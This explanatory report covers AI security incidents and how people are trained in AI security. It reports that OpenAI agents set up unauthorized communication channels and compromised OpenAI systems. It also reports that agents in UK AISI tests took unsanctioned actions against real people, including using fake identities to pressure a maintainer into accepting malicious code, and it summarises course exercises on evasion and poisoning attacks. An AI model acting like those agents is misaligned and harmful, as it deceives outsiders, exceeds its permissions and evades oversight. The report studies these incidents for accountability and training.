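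The period METR studied was also narrow. Nearly all its records came from July 7 to 13, but OpenAI researchers said the models had been setting up unauthorized ways to communicate since at least May. Agents also compromised OpenAI's own systems between July 13 and 19. OpenAI described the earlier training incidents and the later compromise in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, but no outside investigator has published an account of either.

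The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit concerns one of the main subjects that METR had agreed to leave out. A court can order a company to hand over internal records and its staff to testify under oath, so the case could uncover facts that a voluntary investigation cannot. But the case will probably take much longer, and a settlement could keep most of the evidence private. Other developers may also conclude that a detailed public report is risky, since a plaintiff can quote it.

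### UK AISI's own incident

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's announcement, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. The institute stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It published an account in August.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm.

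These figures imply that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or 3%. These rates are a poor guide to how the models behave elsewhere. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The institute had also switched off the developers' filters, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete within the rules.

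The institute acknowledged that it had deliberately given the agents internet access, had not reconsidered that choice quickly enough as models improved, and had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran. The unsanctioned activity had started on July 25, three days before anyone noticed. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that the institute's 35-page technical report lists five contributing factors, and that nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

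### What a tester owes the people affected

Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let UK AISI test their models with the filters off, but the companies could not consent for a volunteer programmer whom an agent might try to deceive. When researchers ask for a safe harbor, they promise to leave other people's data alone, and a government tester should meet at least the same standard.

A tester's first duty is therefore to keep experiments from affecting outsiders. The institute now plans to require a specific justification for internet access and to use monitoring that can block an action as it happens. If that fails, the people affected need to be told quickly, because someone who has opened a malicious file may have to check their computer that day. They also need to be told who was responsible. Otherwise, the maintainer who refused the code might have spent weeks wondering which criminal group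 was behind it.

UK AISI did much of the investigating and notifying. It told GitHub, where the agents had been active, before publishing its report. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, GitHub suspended the account an agent had created, and helped remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. The institute says it also contacted other affected parties. Stopping the tests took an hour, but the institute's report does not include how soon each person was told, which matters more to them.

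UK AISI investigated itself, with help from the two developers, so Rishi Sunak's complaint about companies marking their own homework applies here too. The institute said it intended to have METR do an independent review and was still settling the scope, but no review appears to be public yet. It would be particularly useful if the review covered the institute's ongoing audit of its past tests for similar behavior that nobody noticed at the time.

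### Weaknesses in cryptography

The third case concerns flaws in mathematics rather than in AI systems. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI say that while testing unreleased models, they separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

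The public learned of the discoveries in stages:

1. In late November, rumors spread online that AI had made advances in breaking encryption, though there was no public evidence of a practical break, as Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported.
2. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive US government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems now in use.
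3. That night, eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged organizations everywhere to make the same move. British officials then confirmed that there had been a discovery and said there was "no immediate threat".
4. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs.

The government's messages were confusing. The NSA notice, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), called the discoveries together with quantum computing "a significant threat". On the same day, according to The Rupture Brief (2026), a statement by the NSA and two other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but readers had to work that out for themselves. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

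### The argument over secrecy

Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the affected algorithms, described their methods or said exactly when they found the weaknesses. They say they reported them "promptly", but outsiders cannot check this without the dates.

The case for withholding the methods is strong. Organizations cannot replace their encryption overnight, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish replacing theirs until the first half of 2027. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, so a published method could let them read what they have collected, even if the encryption is later upgraded.

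The case for withholding the algorithms' names is weaker. Suppose a hospital has ten systems to upgrade, can do one a month, and two of them use an affected algorithm. It could secure both in two months if it knew which they were, but would take a little over seven on average if it had to choose the order blindly. Attackers would also benefit from knowing where to look, but only a few kinds of public-key encryption are in wide use, so they can narrow the search themselves. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common kinds, needed replacing. His advice does not show what the models had broken.

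The joint statement quotes the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument is a good reason to keep looking for weaknesses, but it doesn't settle what to publish. It may favor telling defenders more, since secrecy helps less when adversaries are likely to find a flaw anyway. The statement also says that people come to trust cryptography when it survives repeated attempts to break it. This works best when other experts can see the results.

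The Rupture Brief objects that knowledge of where cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. The NSA, as an intelligence agency, could benefit from a weakness that others have not fixed. There is no sign that it tried to preserve an advantage in this case, since it publicly urged its own side to upgrade, which also alerted everyone else. But the public can judge how serious the problem is only from what the companies and governments say.

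### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

Independent experts could assess such a discovery without publishing it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) appeared on November 29. Its 21 members are mostly university researchers, with a few from companies such as IBM, and they serve in a personal capacity. CIRG advises on how to disclose a break, tell those affected and prepare for future breaks.

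The group's first assessment dealt with earlier Anthropic research on lattices, the mathematics behind several of the new post-quantum standards. It did not deal with the weaknesses announced in December, which are in older cryptography that those standards would replace. Anthropic and OpenAI say the research and the weaknesses are unrelated.

Anthropic shared its lattice results with several members of CIRG on November 16, and the group published its view two weeks later. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the new attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best known attacks. The attack therefore poses no practical danger to the current standards, although the group expects improvements. The finding still matters in theory because it means that enlarging these systems in a certain way would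 add less security than experts had believed. The group recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography and developing more alternatives based on different mathematics.

It also asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. Companies rarely publish failed attacks, but such results would help engineers decide which systems to rely on.

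Campus Technology's *Academic and Industry Researchers Join Forces to Advise on AI Security* (2026) suggests that the group could be a model for independent scientific oversight of discoveries made by AI. Its first assessment was quick and clear, and other researchers can check it because Anthropic's papers are public. But the group cannot require companies to share their findings, and it does not appear to have published an assessment of the December weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI could show those weaknesses to a few members in confidence and let the group publish how severe it judges them to be.

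### Speed, independence and completeness

| | Hugging Face break-in | UK AISI's tests | Weaknesses in cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public account | From the victim, five days after the attack began | From the tester, within a month of detection | From the US government, an unknown time after discovery |
| Outside check | METR and Redwood, on the agents' behavior only | None published; METR review planned | British officials confirmed a discovery; no published scientific review |
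| Main omission | An independent assessment of safeguards | When each affected person was told | Algorithms, methods and dates |

The break-in at Hugging Face produced the most thorough public record, partly because Hugging Face is a technology company that could detect the attack and publish its own evidence. A volunteer programmer or a small hospital could seldom do this, so their main protection would be a rule requiring the organization running the agents to tell them about an attack.

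Speed and completeness conflict to some extent. OpenAI published its first account while it was still discovering what its agents had done, and METR revised its findings substantially as more records arrived. Staged deadlines, like those in the draft plan for SAFE, handle this better than a single deadline, which would encourage organizations to publish too early or say nothing for months.

### What three prominent cases cannot show

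These cases became public because a victim noticed, a government body chose to disclose them, or rumors were already circulating, so we can infer little from them about other incidents. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and few have received as much attention. A company that invites investigators in after a well-known break-in may write only a short internal memo about an obscure one.

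The organizations also had unusually large resources. OpenAI could give METR $400,000 of computing for six days' work, about half of an average NSF cybersecurity grant. A small company whose agent sends malicious files to strangers could not offer comparable help and might not interest an investigator.

The cases also do not show how companies respond when an outsider attacks their models. Evidence of a poisoning attack, for example, could be scattered among the suppliers of the developer's training data.

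METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. If a company kept such a log, an auditor could pick 20 ordinary incidents from it at random and check how soon the company told the people affected.

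## Training programs and where their graduates go

Investigating an AI incident or judging a report of a jailbreak requires people who understand both machine learning and security. Existing security staff often need extra training for this, as the 2022 Georgetown–Stanford workshop warned. The US government pays students to study both subjects and pays universities to develop courses. It keeps fairly good records of where its scholarship students first find work, but there is much less evidence of what they learn.

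### Scholarship for Service

Scholarship for Service, long known as CyberCorps, pays for up to three years of a cybersecurity degree. The student must then work in government for at least as long as the scholarship lasted. NSF runs the program with the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. A job at a federally funded research center can count as service, but a job with an ordinary government contractor does not.

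By October 2025 the program had enrolled 6,146 students since 2001 and placed 4,724 of them in jobs, according to NSF's *2025 SFS Biennial Report* (2026). The National Security Agency hired 846, MITRE 355, CISA 135, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT, 70. Many of the public bodies that handle AI flaws and incidents therefore employ graduates of the program, though most trained in conventional security.

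NSF gives a placement rate of 95.3%, which excludes 410 graduates who were still looking for work. Counting them as unplaced would lower the rate to 88%. That is too harsh, because many still had time to find a job. But the official rate could stay high even if hiring stopped, since it leaves out graduates who are still looking.

In February 2026, NSF renamed the program CyberAICorps and extended it to the use of AI in cybersecurity and the security of AI systems. The call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service*, offers universities two routes. On the cybersecurity route, students take at least four courses in cybersecurity and two in AI. On the AI route, meant for people who will protect AI systems, the minimums are reversed. Neither route requires a course on attacking or defending models, so a student could meet the requirements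 with general courses in each subject.

NSF announced the first awards, to 14 universities, in July. Most of the project titles emphasize using AI for cybersecurity. Only two, from Vanderbilt and the University of Central Florida, clearly refer to making AI itself secure. The titles suggest that the renamed program may support AI-assisted defense more than the study of attacks on AI, though titles are a poor guide to what a university will teach.

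The number of new specialists will be small. Each graduate student receives $37,000 a year to live on and $6,000 a year for travel, books and training. The university can claim up to $12,000 more per student each year for running the program. If tuition is $20,000 a year, two years of support cost up to $150,000 per student, and the largest possible grant, $2.5 million, pays for about 16 students. Fourteen such grants would train a little over 200 people.

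### Canceled jobs and a new AI requirement

The CyberCorps scholarship works only if the government hires the people it has paid to train. Agencies including NASA began withdrawing job offers from scholarship holders in February 2025, as the Trump administration cut the federal workforce, according to Defense One's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes*. If graduates don't find a qualifying job within 18 months, the scholarship becomes a loan. One student at Indiana University, who already owed more than $100,000, expected to owe another $150,000. About 250 scholars organized privately to seek help, and many asked lawyers how to get out of the agreement.

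OPM planned a "mass deferment" of the deadlines, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM to pursue ‘mass deferment’ of deadlines for CyberCorps students* (2025). It said that "no scholars have been sent to repayment". This apparently referred only to those caught by the freeze, since NSF's records list 170 graduates in repayment over the life of the program. CISA invited scholars to apply for 100 positions by February 27, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Opens 100 Cyber Roles for Students Through CyberCorps Program*. In April, CISA canceled its summer internships because of a lapse in funding. Congress later restored the money, but the agency did not tell reporters whether it would reinstate the internships.

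The freeze may do lasting damage. A former White House official told Nextgov/FCW, in the report that Defense One carried, that professors may become reluctant to nominate students for the scholarship if earlier students struggle to find jobs. The Indiana student no longer wanted to work for the government.

In spring 2026, OPM and NSF told universities that they could admit new scholars only if they had a plan to teach them skills that combine AI and cybersecurity. The change took effect immediately, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US imposes AI skills requirement on CyberCorps pipeline*. The agencies warned in an email that students enrolling now "will not be employable" in two or three years without a significant background in AI. About 300 existing scholars had enrolled under the old rules. Some told CyberScoop that nobody had informed them directly and that their universities had discouraged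 them from using AI (*Trump officials are steering a cybersecurity scholarship program toward AI*).

NSF replied that students need AI skills by the time they graduate, not when they enter. That is a reasonable demand given how quickly the work is changing, but universities had to plan the new teaching immediately, and the students who most urgently needed jobs learned from the news that their training was out of date. In the same email, NSF suspended the target of placing 70% of graduates in federal jobs, which should help those who can find work with a state or city.

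The program's budget is also uncertain. Mark Montgomery and Sophie McDowall of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, report in CyberScoop's *CyberCorps is adapting to AI. The budget isn’t keeping up* that the administration requested $21.7 million for 2026 and Congress provided $63 million. The administration requested $21.7 million again for 2027. Montgomery and McDowall want Congress to spend more, and cite the Pentagon's estimate that it needs 25,000 more cyber experts.

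An estimate of need is different from a count of vacancies. At a July graduation for government technology fellows, OPM's director said that "this government has starved for talent" (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). Two weeks earlier, the Pentagon had closed applications for a cyber apprenticeship early because it had received more than 15,000 (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*). Many of those applicants may have lacked the right skills. The scholars whose offers agencies withdrew had the skills, but there were too few jobs for them.

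### A course on attacking and defending models

NSF also pays universities to develop courses. Its main security program stopped taking education proposals in July 2025, and NSF now directs applicants to its computing education program and to CyberAICorps, which offers up to $500,000 for new teaching methods and materials. All 14 of the first CyberAICorps awards have the title prefix that NSF reserves for scholarships, so none was for teaching methods or materials. Some older grants continue. NJIT's *Education on Securing AI System under Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* describes a $127,000 project, due to end in July 2027, that is building exercises on attacks against image and voice recognition.

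In *SecureAI*, Nazari, Chan-Tin and colleagues (2026) report detailed results from one NSF-funded course, a set of evening workshops they organized for working professionals at Loyola University Chicago. Each session had an hour of lectures or discussion, with speakers from universities and companies such as Meta and PayPal, and an hour of practical work.

In one exercise, students run evasion attacks on a model whose parameters they know. They measure how often the attacks work, then try defenses such as cleaning up inputs or training the model on manipulated examples. In the next exercise, they attack a model without access to its internals. Later sessions cover privacy, bias, secure deployment and real cases.

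The first run, in 2024, had 12 workshops over six months. Twenty-six people enrolled and five finished. The second run condensed the material into six weekly workshops, and 11 of 30 people finished. Nazari and colleagues credit the shorter format with the higher completion rate, but with so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

For the second run, the organizers tested students' knowledge before and after:

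| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People who took the test | 19 | 5 |
| Average score on AI security | 20% | 56% |
| Median score on AI security | 13% | 47% |

The large rise in the average score compares two different groups, and the people who stayed to the end may have known more at the start. Nineteen people took the first test and averaged three correct answers out of 15, or 57 in total. The five who took the final test gave 42 correct answers in total. If those five had learned nothing, they would also have given 42 at the start, and the other 14 would have needed only about one correct answer each to produce the same starting average. That is unlikely, but the published averages do not rule it out. Comparing each of the five people's final scores with their own first scores would have shown whether they improved.

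Nazari and colleagues conclude that both formats "achieved significant learning outcomes", but the numbers they report don't support so strong a claim. For the first run, they report only that two people took the final test and each got 24 of 30 questions right. The independent evaluator observed that some participants could not unzip a file, while others had years of experience in AI. The same exercise was therefore too hard for some and probably too easy for others. Nazari and colleagues recommend a short entrance test, which would help.

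### Contests, research meetings and short placements

Security contests can also teach these skills. In a capture-the-flag exercise, students break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Kakkad and colleagues gave 15 Carnegie Mellon students two such challenges, each lasting 15 minutes. In the harder one, students carried out a simple poisoning attack by feeding misleading messages to a bakery's chatbot, which learned from its customers, until it misidentified one cookie as another product.

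Afterwards, more students thought that machine learning and security were connected, and more thought such contests were a good way to learn about machine learning. Kakkad and colleagues asked about opinions but did not test whether students could recognize or prevent poisoning in another system. The volunteers were security or contest enthusiasts, so the exercise might appeal less to the machine-learning students who most need it.

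Researchers train one another at specialist meetings such as AISec, a workshop on AI and security, and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. SaTML also runs competitions, and students can still practice on the published conversations from its 2024 contest. But these meetings may reach few practitioners. Kakkad and colleagues asked 12 professionals how they kept up with new threats. Social media was the most popular source, one person mentioned SaTML papers, and nobody mentioned capture-the-flag contests.

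Short placements give students supervised practice. In summer 2025, when many government internships had disappeared, 76 Scholarship for Service students did paid research with professors at 27 universities. This kept them working on security, although they could not learn in a university laboratory how an agency responds to an attack. Contests can also lead to job interviews, as Gray Swan's 2025 agent challenge did for its best entrants. For an employer, a candidate's record of breaking a dozen commercial models is better evidence of skill than a certificate.

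### Who leaves, and what they take with them

Scholarship graduates who entered government work between 2020 and 2025 earned an average of about $82,000 with a bachelor's degree, $88,000 with a master's and $115,000 with a doctorate, though the doctoral figure covers only 42 people. AI companies pay their researchers far more, so the scholarship is less able to keep the people those companies want most in government.

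Suppose a master's student receives $126,000 over two years, with $86,000 in stipends and allowances and $40,000 in tuition. If a company would pay the graduate $40,000 a year more than the government, two years of service would cost $80,000 in lost pay, which is less than repaying the $126,000. If the company would pay $100,000 a year more, the graduate could repay everything and still come out $74,000 ahead after two years, ignoring interest and taxes. Few have done this so far, since only about 3% of graduates are in repayment and some of them probably wanted a government job but could not find one. More may do so as the program starts training AI specialists.

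It is harder to tell how long graduates stay after their service. NSF reports a survey of 440 people who had finished their service one to eight years earlier. About 48% had left their first position within three years, but the survey counted changing positions with the same employer as leaving, so many of them may still work for the government. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that such surveys were unreliable because only 32% to 50% of graduates replied. OPM has since changed its records system to collect the information directly, but the change came too late for the 2025 report.

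A government that loses a trained specialist may still benefit from the training. NSF's report profiles ten alumni whom the program has honored, and five of them have worked for or founded companies. One, Dan Guido, started the security firm Trail of Bits, which has worked on more than a dozen programs for DARPA and the Defense Department. Another, Elizabeth Schweinsberg, spent nine years at Facebook and Google and now works for the agency that runs Medicare. The careers of honored alumni are not typical, but they show that people and skills move both ways between government and industry.

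People who change jobs also spread knowledge that companies would otherwise keep to themselves. In Arrow's account, this discourages investment in research, but society benefits when research that has already been done is shared. A researcher who moves from a company to a public testing body brings an understanding of how developers build their safeguards, which an outsider might take months to acquire.

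A professor's departure from a university is a more serious loss than an engineer's departure from an agency, because the professor would also have trained future students. An NSF workshop in March 2025 brought together 18 faculty members and administrators from US universities and colleges. Its report called expert teachers critical to expanding AI education, especially since universities have to compete with companies and one another for them. Scholarship for Service does little to replace those teachers. Its rules let up to 10% of scholars become educators at participating universities, but only 16 of the 4,724 people placed have done so. Only about 3.5% of its recent graduates earned doctorates. CSET's *The Core of Federal Cyber Talent* reports that the professors who run the program on campus want room for more doctoral students.

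Joint appointments can reduce this loss. Javier Rando and Xander Davies, who worked on the 2025 poisoning experiments, each belonged both to a university and to Anthropic or UK AISI. Such researchers can teach students about problems in real products if their employer lets them discuss them. They also have a conflict of interest if they evaluate their employer's models.

Short government posts, such as the "tours of duty" some UK AISI staff serve, are a less stable form of exchange. The institute gets people it could not afford for a whole career, and companies later get employees who know how government testers think. But an agency with constant turnover has to keep training new staff, and it has more trouble maintaining the long collaborations with developers that uncover the most complex flaws.

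### Testing whether the training works

OPM completed an evaluation of Scholarship for Service in 2025 and found that 72% of supervisors considered the program's graduates better than other employees in similar jobs. However, the program selects strong students, who might have done just as well without it, and OPM helps run the program it was evaluating. About 14% of graduates who had recently finished their service said an employer had sent them for basic training they should already have had, and about half of those needed it in cybersecurity.

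Studies of individual courses have a different weakness because they often rely on students' ratings of themselves. Self-ratings can fall when people learn how much they don't know. In *AI-Cybersecurity Education Through Designing AI-based Cyberharassment Detection Lab* (2024), the share of students in one term who said they knew little or nothing about how machine learning works rose from 62% before the exercise to 78% after it. The students may have become more realistic, or the exercise may have confused them. *Maestro*, a University of California, Irvine project that teaches students to attack and defend models, also collected student feedback on its 2022 course, which can help teachers improve the course but is weak evidence of skill.

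Quizzes can measure what people learn from training. *Panda or not Panda?* (2023) describes an interactive tool that explains evasion attacks. People answered nine questions before using the tool, then the same nine and ten new ones afterwards. However, someone who can answer questions about an attack may still be unable to stop one.

A practical test would be closer to the job. *AI Security Literacy* (2026) describes a game for children in grades six to eight that includes a good model for one. The player adds a defense to an image classifier, and the game attacks again with a method adapted to that defense. Many published defenses have failed this kind of test. The game's designers collected no data on learning, and learning has also yet to be measured for *Breakable Machine* (2025), a classroom game in which pupils try to fool a webcam classifier. An adult course could adapt the first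 game's test by giving each student an unfamiliar model with a planted flaw and recording whether the student finds it and whether the repair withstands a new attack.

The results would be more informative with a comparison group. When a course has more qualified applicants than places, the organizers could choose by lottery and give the same practical test to those not selected. If 60% of trained and 40% of untrained people could find the flaw, a study would need about 100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. No single evening course is that large, but the 14 new scholarship programs could reach that size together. NSF already requires each program to have an evaluation plan and an evaluator who does not lead the project, so it could ask them all to use the same test.

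Such a study should also count the people who drop out, since a course that only five of 26 people finish has failed most of its students, however much those five learn. Payroll records would be more reliable than surveys for tracking the careers of graduates still in government. The most useful figure would be how many graduates work on the security of AI systems five years later, in any sector. A placement rate is less useful because it ignores the kind of work graduates do, counting someone who resets passwords at a federal agency as a success and someone who leaves government to repair a chatbot used by millions as a loss.
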